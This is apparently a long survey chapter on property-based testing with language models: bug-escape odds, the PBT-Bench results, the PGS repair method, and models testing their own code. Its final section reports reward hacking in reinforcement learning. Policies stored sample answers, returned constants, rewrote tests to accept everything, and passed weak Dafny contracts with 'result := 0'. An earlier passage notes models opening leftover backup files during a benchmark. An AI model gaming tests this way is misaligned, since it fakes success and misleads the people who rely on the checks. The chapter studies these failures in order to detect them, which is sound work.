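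Individual metamorphic properties often missed bugs that they seemed likely to catch. One states that inserting a key and deleting a different key gives the same result in either order. It misses the buggy version of insertion that discards the existing tree, because both orders then leave only the inserted key. Hughes needed sixteen metamorphic properties to cover the operations, but only five model-based ones.

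Narrow preconditions also caused properties to miss bugs. Hughes's first property for two insertions was that their order doesn't matter, which is false when they insert the same key with different values. Requiring the keys to differ makes the property true, but it can then no longer catch the version of insertion that fails to update an existing key. A better repair is to keep the case of equal keys and require the later value to replace the earlier one.

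Hughes left one bug out of the speed comparison because it also affected the generator. The generator built its trees with the faulty insertion code, which created duplicate keys, so correct deletion and merging code received invalid trees and failed too. A separate property that checks the generator's output identifies this problem.

A generator can also make a property vacuous. Hughes wanted to check that insertion alone can build every tree the program produces. This property can't fail on trees from his generator, because the generator uses only insertion, so he had to check it on the results of deletion and merging.

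The comparison covers one short program and eight bugs that its author chose, so the exact averages won't apply to other software. Comparing the tree with a sorted list worked well because the list is much simpler. Hughes recommends metamorphic properties when a model would take a lot of work to write, or would be so similar to the real program that both might contain the same mistake.

### The chance that a bug escapes

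Suppose that each input the generator draws exposes a bug with probability *p*. The probability that *n* independent inputs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In the first section's example, where *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance of missing the bug is 37%. With 200 inputs, it falls to 13%. Reducing it to 5% takes roughly 3/*p* inputs, which is 299 when the bug shows on one input in a hundred and 2,995 when it shows on one in a thousand. Repeating a test with fresh inputs is equivalent to drawing more inputs at once, so ten runs of 100 leave only a 0.004% chance of missing the example bug.

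Here *p* depends on the property as well as on the generator, because an input exposes a bug only if the output is wrong and the property rejects it. If *p* stays constant, a failure takes 1/*p* inputs on average. Hughes's averages for the merging bug then correspond to a *p* of 2% for the postcondition and 12% for the model-based property. Over 100 inputs, the postcondition would miss the bug 13% of the time and the model-based property almost never. His slowest metamorphic property, at 714 inputs, would miss its bug in about 87% of such runs. (These are rough figures, since QuickCheck tends to draw larger inputs as a test goes on.)

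Changing the generator can raise *p* without changing the property. Hughes found that a randomly drawn key already occurred in a randomly drawn tree in only 21% of cases, so most tests of insertion were checking that inserting one key did not also insert an unrelated one. Drawing keys from a smaller range raised the share to 55%.

The choice of range matters most for bugs that depend on two equal values. The false property "*x* and *y* always differ" failed on 3.3% of pairs from QuickCheck's normal generator and on 9.3% of pairs from the smaller range. If *x* and *y* came uniformly from all 64-bit integers, they would in practice never be equal.

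Naziri and colleagues show a model-written test for PostgreSQL that uses the same idea. It checks a function that returns the *n*th value in a range of rows by comparing its result with a list of all the values in that range. The rows' sort keys come from only five numbers and the empty value NULL, so ties are common, and the test found a bug that requires a tie. When a query excluded rows tied with the current one, the function returned NULL even though another row remained.

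Some programs output so little about what they did that a test needs a special input to expose a fault. The manual for the job scheduler cronie states which lines in a schedule file define settings and which define jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it interpreted a line. A model-written test therefore writes 1,000 settings, the most cronie allows, and then adds the line to be tested. Cronie reports an error if it reads that line as another setting.

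If the generator can't produce an input that triggers the bug, *p* is zero and drawing more inputs doesn't help. In a study by Vikram and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a test of `cumsum` that draws lists of at most ten numbers. A test with a similar generator would never expose the sorting function that leaves longer lists unsorted, whichever property it checked.

### PBT-Bench

*PBT-Bench*, introduced in the previous section, measures how well language models choose both properties and inputs. It contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries and grouped into 100 problems. A language model proposed the bugs and people reviewed them. Each bug breaks a documented rule, but the library's existing tests still pass. Jing and colleagues also confirmed that a suitable generator could find each bug.

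The bugs have three levels of difficulty. The 87 easiest need at most one special condition to appear, such as a value in a certain range. Another 184 need several conditions at once, and the remaining 94 appear only across several calls or when a test compares runs.

Eight models tried every problem three times with each of two prompts, for 4,800 attempts. The open prompt asked for a test that fails because of a bug in the library, and the models wrote example-based tests. The property prompt told them to use Hypothesis, derive at least five tests from the documentation, and run each on 200 inputs, twice Hypothesis's default. Jing and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.8.

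Each test ran on the faulty library and then again with one bug repaired. The bug counted as found if the test failed the first time and passed the second. A wrong property that fails both times therefore doesn't change the score. Recall is the share of a problem's bugs that a model found, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Recall with the property prompt | Recall with the open prompt |
|---|---|---|
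| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 53.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 50.1% |

Opus 4.8 gained most from the property prompt. With the open prompt, it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but then usually stopped, so it found all of them in only 12%. Its recall was almost the same with the full property prompt as with a shorter prompt with instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the documentation, but no list of kinds of property. Qwen 3.6 Plus did benefit from the list, with recall rising from 71.3% under the shorter prompt to 78.0% under the full one.

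Small differences between models in the table mean little. When Jing and colleagues tried two rewordings of the property prompt on Sonnet 4.6, its recall was 76.2% with one and 84.2% with the other. The researchers also discarded or redesigned problems that both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 solved completely in a trial, so a recall of 83.4% does not mean that the model misses a sixth of all bugs in ordinary software. Newer models are now available.

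The previous section gave the most common causes of the misses in the 320 sampled failures, and the table gives the full breakdown.

| Why the test missed the bug | Open prompt | Property prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The assertion was wrong | 59% | 21% |
| The hand-picked inputs missed the bug | 32% | 0% |
| A filter discarded the triggering input | 0% | 31% |
| The generator's range missed the triggering input | 0% | 31% |
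| The test checked the library against itself | 8% | 14% |
| The assertion was too weak | 1% | 1% |
| The test did not run | 0% | 3% |

The filters used `assume()` to discard inputs. One of Sonnet 4.6's tests discarded any input in which two values were equal, but the bug occurred only with duplicate values. Another discarded searches for values already in a sorted list, which were the searches that went wrong. Both filters resemble the weaker of Hughes's two repairs, in which a precondition excludes an awkward case that the property should have described. Filters accounted for 75% of GLM 5.1's sampled failures.

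Input ranges were the main problem for Gemini 3 Flash, accounting for 50% of its failures. In one case from another model, the bug affected control characters, such as tabs, but the generator produced text without any. In other cases, the generator drew from all integers when only a narrow range would trigger the bug.

The shares are approximate because fixed rules, rather than human readers, assigned these causes from each test's text and results. They still suggest that models working from good documentation rarely write assertions that are too weak. More often, the models fail to test their assertions on the right inputs. Jing and colleagues propose warning models not to filter out suspicious-looking inputs, but they have not tested whether this helps.

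Property-based and example-based tests also found different bugs. With the property prompt, Sonnet 4.6 found 317 of the 365 bugs (86.8%) in at least two of its three runs. Adding the bugs that met the same threshold with the open prompt raised the share to 95.1%, and combining all eight original models and both prompts raised it to 99.5%.

Nothing found the remaining two bugs reliably. The first is in a two-way dictionary, where updating one dictionary with another replaces the old contents instead of adding to them. About 70% of inputs expose this bug once a test makes that kind of call, but the models rarely wrote tests that did. The second is in a library for TOML configuration files and appears only when a file splits one table into three or more sections, with other tables in between. The models would have needed a much more specialised generator to find it. Drawing more inputs might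 help with the second bug, but not with the first.

A mistake in the setup also gave some models a shortcut. Backup files sometimes remained in the test environment, and in 383 of the 4,800 attempts a model opened one or compared it with the faulty code. Jing and colleagues fixed the mistake, repeated the affected runs and found no detectable effect on recall.

### Generators for larger programs

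Naziri and colleagues also compared Agentic-PBT with fuzzers, tools that generate large numbers of inputs and mostly look for crashes. They counted how many branches (the alternative paths at a program's decision points) each tool's inputs reached in 12 hours. Agentic-PBT's tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches as the best fuzzer on the compilers GCC and Clang, and 85% as many on PostgreSQL. This comparison favours the fuzzers because they explored each whole program, while the tests concentrated on 30 features. When all the tools tested the same 50 PyTorch functions, Agentic-PBT reached the most branches.

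On the two compilers, the best fuzzer found 23 crashes and Agentic-PBT found four, none of which the fuzzers found. Most of the bugs that Agentic-PBT found produced wrong output without crashing the program, which a fuzzer usually can't detect. Naziri and colleagues therefore suggest using fuzzers to supply the inputs and language models to supply the properties.

An agent can also find an input that triggers a bug and then lose it, as in the PyTorch case from the previous section. There, `torch.fft.ifftshift`, which rearranges the results of a Fourier transform, failed on calls that gave it no dimensions to rearrange. Agentic-PBT's final test left out such calls, so anyone who kept only that test would have missed the bug.

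The agent's instructions may encourage this kind of omission. When a generator can't produce exactly the valid inputs, the agent is supposed to leave out some valid ones rather than include invalid ones. It is also supposed to revise a test whose failure looks like a false alarm, and narrowing the generator is an easy way to make the failure disappear. Both instructions reduce false alarms at the risk of missing bugs. Naziri and colleagues recommend that agents record the inputs they exclude, and that evaluations count the bugs in an agent's reports as well as those its final tests can find.

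## Properties written by the model that wrote the code

Most of the properties discussed so far tested programs written by people. When a language model also writes the program, it may misread the task in the same way in both the code and the property, so the wrong code passes the test. He and colleagues argue that properties can break this "cycle of self-deception", in which tests repeat the faulty logic of the code, but whether they do depends on the kind of mistake.

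### Errors of computation and of interpretation

A model makes a computation error when it interprets the task correctly but carries it out incorrectly, for example by ending a loop one step early or miscalculating an expected output. It makes an interpretation error when it mistakes the task for a different one.

Properties help with errors of computation because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with prime factors. In the comparison described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 solved 63.0% of 100 contest problems and wrote a correct check for 87.0%. After He and colleagues discarded checks that contradicted the sample answers in the problem statement, the model had a correct check for 93.0% of the problems, including at least 30 of the 37 it failed to solve.

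Contest problems suit this approach unusually well because they come with precise task descriptions and sample answers. Everyday requests to a coding model are often vaguer.

### A misreading that passes every test

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns "the second largest number in a list". The user wants the second largest *distinct* value, so [7, 7, 4] should give 4. The model takes the phrase to mean the second item after sorting from largest to smallest, which is 7. It writes code that returns this item, and then the following test:

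```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 9), min_size=2))
def test_second_largest(xs):
    y = second_largest(xs)
    assert y in xs
    assert sum(x > y for x in xs) <= 1
    assert sum(x >= y for x in xs) >= 2
```

The assertions require that the result is in the list, that at most one item is larger, and that at least two items are as large or larger. Under the model's reading, these assertions form a complete invariant because only the second item in sorted order satisfies all three. The table shows the results of checking three programs against them.

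| Program | Result for [4, 7] | Result for [7, 7, 4] | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the second item in sorted order | 4 | 7 | passes |
| Scans the list once, but forgets the old maximum when it finds a new one | minus infinity | 7 | fails |
| Returns the second largest distinct value | 4 | 4 | fails |

The second program has a computation error, which the property catches without an expected output. But the program based on the misreading passes on every list, and the only program that does what the user wanted fails.

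Better inputs don't help. The generator already draws from only ten numbers, so ties are common, and a million more lists would all pass. Let S′(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is correct for *x* under the model's reading of the task. If the program *f* meets S′ on every input, and S′(*x*, *y*) implies the property P(*x*, *y*), then P(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is always true. Mutants don't help either, because a test can catch every mutant of a program that solves the wrong task and still accept that program.

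A partial property would do less damage. "The result is in the list" and "shuffling the list changes nothing" hold under both readings, so they raise no false alarms, but they can't expose the misreading. The relation "adding another copy of the largest number never changes the answer" would expose it, but a model that reads the task by position has no reason to propose this relation, since it is false under that reading.

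A sample answer can expose the misreading only if the two readings give different outputs for that input. The sample [7, 7, 4] → 4 contradicts the model's property, while [3, 9, 5] → 5 fits both readings.

### The Property-Generated Solver

He and colleagues built a repair method around properties and sample answers. They first posted it as *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (2025), and He and colleagues presented a revised version, the Property-Generated Solver (PGS), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It works as follows:

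1. A language model acting as the "Generator" writes a program from the task description.
2. A model acting as the "Tester", which may be the same one, proposes five properties from the description and writes code to check each.
3. PGS tries the checks on the task's public examples, which come with correct outputs, and discards any property that contradicts them.
4. The Tester writes 64 varied inputs.
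5. PGS inserts the remaining checks into the program, so that a violation stops it with an error, and runs it on the public examples and the new inputs.
6. Among the inputs that violate a property, the Tester picks the one with the fewest tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. It gives the Generator this input, the program's output and the violated property.
7. The Generator revises the program, and the cycle repeats until everything passes or the Generator has made five revisions.

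In one worked example, numbered players pass a ball, each always to the same person. Each starting player's total is their own number plus the numbers of everyone who receives the ball, and the program must find the starting player with the largest total. The Generator's program used a shortcut for long games. The Tester required the shortcut to match a pass-by-pass simulation in games of up to 100 passes. With three players and four passes, the simulation gave a total of 4 for one starting player, but the shortcut gave 5. The Generator dropped the shortcut and wrote a correct program with a different algorithm.

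The simulation recomputes the answer and is useful because it is much simpler than the shortcut, but it doesn't protect against a misreading of the problem. If the model had thought the starting player's own number didn't count, it would probably have left that number out of both calculations, and only the public examples could have revealed the mistake.

In the other worked example, the property itself is wrong. The task is to make all the digits of a binary string equal with the fewest digit inversions, where each step inverts a run of digits at either end. The faulty program keeps two running totals and returns the smaller, and the Tester's check requires both to be finite. PGS reports a violation on the string 0011, but working through the code by hand shows that the program returns the correct answer, 2. One of the two totals is infinite for every string that contains both digits, which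 is harmless. The program is wrong on other strings, such as 010, and the Generator's revision was correct, so the false alarm still led to a working program. The public examples are a poor filter for such a check because they give correct outputs but not correct values for a program's internal variables.

### How much the properties contributed

The table below shows the share of problems Claude Sonnet 4 solved, averaged over five runs. The competing methods also revise code after feedback, for example by having the model explain and debug its own program, and each could make up to five revisions.

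| Benchmark | No revision | Best rival method | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 97.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| MBPP (short functions) | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| CodeContests (contest problems) | 42.1% | 49.9% | 55.9% |

On SWE-bench, which uses real issues from software projects, PGS raised the share from 65.5% to 70.2%. The model is no longer current. On the first three benchmarks in the table, PGS leads the best rival by 0.6 to 2.7 points, about the same as the variation between runs or a little more. Its 6-point lead on CodeContests is about three times that variation.

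With DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench, PGS repaired 34.0% of the programs that had failed at first, compared with 17.4% for an ordinary loop based on the available tests. With feedback from all of the benchmark's hidden tests, which a real user wouldn't have, the model repaired 40.8%. The Tester's properties and inputs therefore provided most of the improvement over the ordinary loop that a full set of correct tests could have provided. Even with correct feedback, more than half of the failed programs remained unrepaired, so the model's ability to repair its code was often the limit.

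Part of the gain came from how PGS describes a failure. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the model got one chance to fix each program that had failed a public example. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, the pass rate was 28.1% with no feedback, 32.0% when the model saw the input with the expected and actual outputs, and 36.2% when it saw the same failure described as a violated property. The experiment shows that a general rule helped the model find the cause of a failure. It doesn't show that properties avoid wrong expected outputs in tests, because the expected outputs here were all correct.

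Simpler failing inputs also helped. The shortest failing input raised the pass rate on easy contest problems by an average of 13.2 points across three models, compared with 9.1 for the longest.

He and colleagues also added the parts of PGS one at a time, using DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 64.4% |
| Report the shortest failing input | 67.2% |
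| Describe failures as violated properties | 68.5% |
| Discard properties that contradict public examples | 71.6% |
| Allow several rounds of revision | 76.5% |

Adding properties gained only 1.3 points, and filtering them gained another 3.1, so wrong properties had been cancelling much of the benefit. The 1.3-point gain is harder to interpret because He and colleagues label its starting point, 64.4%, as ordinary example feedback but report the same figure for the model with no feedback.

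The paper's failure analysis shows roughly what the properties missed. Before any revision, 25.3% of DeepSeek-R1's programs gave a wrong answer. After PGS inserted the checks, about half of these stopped with a property violation, while 12.6% of all programs still gave a wrong answer. The test inputs exposed the errors in these remaining programs, but every property accepted the incorrect output. The properties were either too weak or based on the same misreading as the code, and the figures don't separate the two. The share of passing programs stayed at 64.4%, which suggests that the filtered properties raised few false alarms on correct code.

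### Programs that pass their unit tests

PGS measures whether properties help a model repair its code. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang and colleagues, also at ICML 2026) measures how often programs that pass a benchmark's unit tests fail model-written property-based tests, using a method called X-PBT. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs for problems from HumanEval and MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property.

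MBPP+ also has a larger private set of tests. Among programs that passed those as well, 3.6% to 7.4% still failed a property.

A failure can have three causes: a fault in the program that the unit tests missed, a wrong property, or a mistake in the benchmark. Holloway and colleagues checked by hand and found that 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. Benchmarks such as MBPP+ take their expected outputs from the reference solution, so a program that makes the same mistake passes every example-based test. A property derived from the task description can still expose the mistake.

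At least 26% of the failures were therefore real, so at most 74% were false alarms. The share of false alarms is lower if some of the remaining 74% came from faults in the models' programs alone. Without a count of those failures, the range of 2.8% to 15.3% is only an upper limit on the share of accepted programs that the properties showed to be wrong.

Bugs like these may also have led earlier studies that relied on reference solutions to count some correct properties as wrong.

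In an earlier and smaller study, *From Prompts to Properties*, Bose (2025) tested two already old models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, on 100 problems from each of MBPP and HumanEval. The models listed each problem's properties and then wrote code to satisfy them. Bose sorted the lists by hand and found that the models had left out 9% to 13% of the necessary properties. Bose then turned the properties into Hypothesis tests, which 43% to 52% of the solutions passed fully, 18% to 23% failed outright, and the rest passed in part.

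Bose's conclusion that unit tests overestimate correctness rests on an uneven comparison. On MBPP, StarCoder scored 52% on property tests and 58.8% on unit tests, but the unit-test figure is the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes. With a single attempt, its unit-test score was 49.1%, slightly below the property score.

### Changing the property writer

If models wrote lenient properties for their own code, properties written by other models should reject more of that code. Holloway and colleagues tested this with a round robin, in which models wrote properties for each other's programs. The choice of model to write the properties did not explain the failure rates, so they can't be attributed to models favouring their own code.

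He and colleagues made a similar swap in PGS. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Code writer | Property writer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | none | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Coder | 74.9% |
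| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-30B | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5% |

A model that solves more problems by itself also writes more useful properties, and switching models brings no benefit beyond that. He et al. take the gains from pairing different models as evidence that PGS doesn't depend on the code writer and property writer sharing biases. However, the models are not entirely separate, because the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in these experiments is a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its larger R1.

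Neither swap can rule out a misreading that all the models share. If three models all take "second largest" to mean the second item in sorted order, all nine pairings of program and property in the round robin pass, just as they would if every program were correct.

A second model catches fewer misreadings the more often it misreads the same tasks as the first. Suppose each model misreads one task in ten. If their misreadings are independent, both misread the same task only once in a hundred tasks, and even then they may misread it differently, which would make the test fail. If they always misread the same tasks in the same way, a wrong program passes on one task in ten, just as with a single model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) takes a pessimistic view of code review by models of the same family, which learn from similar data. It argues that the chance of both models missing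 an error approaches the chance of a single model missing it, rather than the product of their individual chances.

Models from different companies fail on some of the same tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents from four companies on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code from the one before. On the first attempt, all ten agents failed to complete the same 16% of the chains. If their failures had been independent, all ten would be expected to fail on fewer than one of the 280 chains.

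Some requests are hard, so this overlap doesn't prove that the agents misread them in the same way. The descriptions were also clearer than many real ones, since models from three families had to accept each one as a fair match for the hidden tests. But the overlap still makes agreement between models much weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. The agents' own tests were also weak evidence, and barely lowered the chance that a finished request contained a mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta told an agent each time a request failed verification, and allowed one repair, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

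### Keeping the code out of sight

Another precaution is to hide the program from the model that writes the properties. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of doing this with unit tests. They collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the same models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new session from the task description alone caught 25%. A fault counted as caught only if the test also passed on the reference solution.

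Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues kept the least obvious fault for each task, but the difference between them is more informative. The tests written from the description were often less likely to reach the faulty behaviour than the others, yet they caught more faults, so their assertions were probably more accurate. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests didn't remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. The models wrote better tests from a deliberately vague description alone than from a full description with the code.

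These were example-based tests, and a model may copy a wrong output from code more readily than a wrong rule. The check on infinite costs in PGS refers to the faulty program's own variables, which suggests that properties can also follow the code too closely.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, directly compared testing by a new session of the model that wrote the code with testing by a different model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and tested them. GPT-5.5 and a separate session of Claude Sonnet 5.5 then each wrote their own properties and examples, first from the specification and later with the code in view. Sion and April measured how many of 46 deliberate faults each set of tests caught.

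| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, in the session that built the service | 85.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5, in a new session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, in a new session | 85.1% |

Using a new session helped, but switching to a new model didn't. The study tested only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5's weaker result may reflect its ability at this task rather than its independence. All of Sonnet's programs were correct, so there were no shared misreadings to observe. The original session did worse because it left things untested. For example, the documents service had to tie the key that prevents a repeated payment to the user rather than the login session. Sonnet programmed this correctly every time but never tested it in the session that wrote the code.

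For errors of interpretation, the testers' questions may matter more than the faults they caught. Sion and April had deliberately left five points of one specification open. When Sonnet worked from the specification in a new session, before seeing any code, it asked in seven of ten runs whether "case-insensitive" covered letters outside the basic English set, and in eight of ten whether an empty payment key was valid. Neither question came up in the session that built the service, and GPT-5.5 never asked them either. In the "second largest" task, the equivalent question is whether repeated values count once, which the user could answer in a word.

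## Training code against properties the model did not write

In most of the experiments so far, wrong code passed a test by accident. A policy in reinforcement learning can instead learn to pass without doing the task. This is easiest to study when the property is fixed and the policy can change only its code. (The next section covers policies that write the specification too.)

Two ways to cheat are especially easy to program: a lookup table that stores the outputs for inputs the policy has already seen, and a constant function that returns the same value for every input.

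### Lookup tables and constant functions

Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the prompt gives one example, in which [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3]. In the table below, "fresh" means that a generator draws a new list for each test.

| Program | The example [3, 1, 2] | Order, on fresh lists | Order and rearrangement, on fresh lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2] and leaves any other list unchanged | passes | fails | fails |
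| Always returns an empty list | fails | passes | fails |

The lookup table fails both property tests because the generator almost never draws the stored list. Storing more lists hardly helps. Even a table that gave acceptable outputs for 95% of the generator's draws would almost always fail a test of 100 lists. (A table that covered every valid input would simply be a correct program.)

The constant function passes the ordering test on every list, so generating more lists won't expose the error. Only testing the stronger property will.

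The training software has to draw new inputs throughout training. If it reuses the same inputs for every update, the policy can learn those specific cases, as it can with example-based tests.

Hidden example-based tests also stop lookup tables from passing, if somebody knows the right outputs. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 programs written for contest problems by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a dishonest pattern. Of these, 56 stored sample inputs and outputs, and four returned a constant or a similar guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every hidden test. The other one also contained a correct general algorithm, so its stored answers made no difference. The main advantage of a property against memorising is therefore that it can check any number of new inputs without anyone working out the outputs.

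A policy can also learn to store answers by training on a different task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which they could edit both the solution file and the test file. The researchers first showed the models about 15,600 worked solutions, of which 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of the puzzles, almost always by replacing the test with one that accepts everything.

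This model then attempted ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each. Of its solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% hard-coded answers, compared with 3% before any of this training. Another language model judged which solutions were hard-coded, and it agreed moderately to substantially with human reviewers. A property is therefore fixed only if the policy can't write to the file that contains it, and even then the policy may have already learned bad behavior, such as hard-coding, in earlier training.

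Wrong tests encourage cheating because correct code can't pass them. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 contest problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at ways around the tests, such as recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. It also scored worse on unrelated tests of its conduct, including one where a trading assistant has a motive to frame a colleague. A wrong property would probably create a similar incentive, since only incorrect code could satisfy it and earn the reward.

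### Rewards from type annotations

Weak checks don't always lead to widespread cheating. In *Option-GRPO*, Kadam (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to use 12 Python libraries it barely knew. The training used GRPO, which samples a group of programs for each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Option-GRPO is a version that also teaches the model useful sequences of library calls.

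Software generated the tests for these tasks from the libraries' type annotations, which state what kind of value each function takes and returns, and from assertions in the source code. It produced four tests per function on average. Kadam's examples check that reading a file produces a table, that filtering a three-row table leaves at most three rows, and that running the same query twice gives the same result.

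These are weak checks of the kinds described earlier. The filter in the second example should keep two of the three rows, but code that keeps none or all of them also passes. The examples also use small fixed inputs, so they offer little protection against memorising.

The main part of the reward was 0.3 if the program stopped with an error, 0.5 if it ran but returned nothing, 0.7 if its output had the right type, and 1 if it passed the property tests. A policy could therefore get most of this reward by writing programs that returned any value of the right type.

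To find out what the tests had missed, Kadam scored the programs again by comparing their outputs with those of a reference solution. The comparison also included 132 new tasks based on the libraries' official tutorials. The table gives the share of programs that passed.

| Tasks | Scorer | Untrained model | Plain GRPO | Option-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the training software | Property tests | 28.5% | 52.7% | 61.4% |
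| Generated by the training software | Reference outputs | – | 44.7% | 54.2% |
| From tutorials | Property tests | – | 50.8% | 57.3% |
| From tutorials | Reference outputs | 21.4% | 43.6% | 51.8% |

The trained models kept most of their gains under the stricter scorer, which suggests that they had not mostly learned to game the property tests. From the first row to the last, the pass rate fell by 7.1 points for the untrained model, 9.1 for plain GRPO and 9.6 for Option-GRPO. The untrained model lost about a quarter of its starting rate, while the trained models each lost about a sixth. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks change along with the scorer, and no score for the untrained model separates the two effects.

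Many wrong programs still passed all the property tests. Of the solutions that passed, 91.2% also matched the reference output. The figure was 95.4% for tasks that needed a single library call, 88.5% for short combinations of calls, and 76.6% for full programs.

Kadam also looked at programs whose output had the right type, which was enough to earn a reward of 0.7. The output was wrong in 18.2% of these cases for plain GRPO and 8.1% for Option-GRPO. Kadam takes the lower figure as a sign that Option-GRPO wasn't exploiting the reward. That is plausible, but Option-GRPO was also the more accurate model, so it may just have made fewer ordinary mistakes that happened to have the right type. Without the same figure for the untrained model, we can't tell whether training made such outputs more or less common.

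Training for Option-GRPO also included a small reward for programs that agreed with the others in their group. This helps when mistakes vary from program to program, but it can't detect a shortcut that the whole group shares, since all 16 programs would agree perfectly if they returned the same constant.

The real solution was often short, which may explain why the policy rarely cheated. When a task needs only one call to the right function, making up a value of the right type is not much easier. A policy has much more to gain from returning a constant on contest problems.

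### Constants that pass a proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes a contract of preconditions and postconditions. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract on every valid input, whereas a property-based test checks only a sample of them.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny code for 618 programming tasks. A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The training software gave no reward to programs that altered the contract or made Dafny skip the proof. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581.

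Tan then read some of the programs. The contract for one task, Cowbell Packing, had only the postcondition `result >= 0`, and the policy's entire solution was `result := 0`. Dafny correctly verified it because 0 satisfies that postcondition.

Better input sampling would not have helped, because this program satisfies its contract on every input, as Dafny had in effect already checked. The 265 separate tasks didn't reveal the problem either, because they came from the same source and some of them had equally weak contracts. New tasks can show that a policy has memorised its training tasks, but a policy that has learned to return constants will keep earning rewards on any task whose contract accepts them.

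Other contracts revealed the answer. In a task about the remaining area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the prompt included the code for that function. The policy called the function and returned its result. Unlike the constant, this program is correct on every input and would satisfy a user, but it is nearly useless for training because the policy learns to copy a name from the contract instead of solving the problem. The same thing could happen in a property-based test that compares the output with a reference solution, if the policy's code can call that solution.

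GRPO makes weak contracts especially influential early in training. A group of programs provides a signal only if some score higher than others. If the reward is simply 1 or 0, and each of eight programs succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − *q*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *q*)<sup>8</sup>

Suppose the policy solves a hard task correctly 1% of the time but satisfies a weak contract 30% of the time by returning a constant. About 8% of groups for the hard task would then be mixed, compared with about 94% for the weak contract. The policy would at first learn mostly from the weak contract. Tan likewise attributes part of the rapid early improvement to tasks that were easy or exploitable.

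Tan based the diagnosis on five tasks whose solutions the training software had logged, so it is unknown how much of the 0.581 reward came from constants and leaked answers. To remove tasks that could be solved this way, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the contracts in a larger collection for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, which cut the collection from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. When Tan trained the model again on the filtered tasks, its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The drop from 0.581 doesn't measure how much the model had cheated, because the new tasks were also harder, came from more sources and required a different answer format.

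Weak contracts are common in other Dafny collections too. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. Of 3,910 contracts from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) were weak. In one of the benchmarks, 70.2% of the supposedly strong contracts in single-method files were weak. One of these, for a program that counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, required only that the count not be negative. The original program returns 462 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, but a program that always returns 0 also verifies against this contract.

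The method could screen contracts before training. To show that a contract is weak, Silva and colleagues' tool mutates the original program, keeps the mutants that Dafny still verifies, and uses Hypothesis to search for an input on which a mutant and the original return different outputs. To show that a contract is strong, it uses Dafny to attempt a proof, from the contract alone, that two calls with the same input must return the same output.

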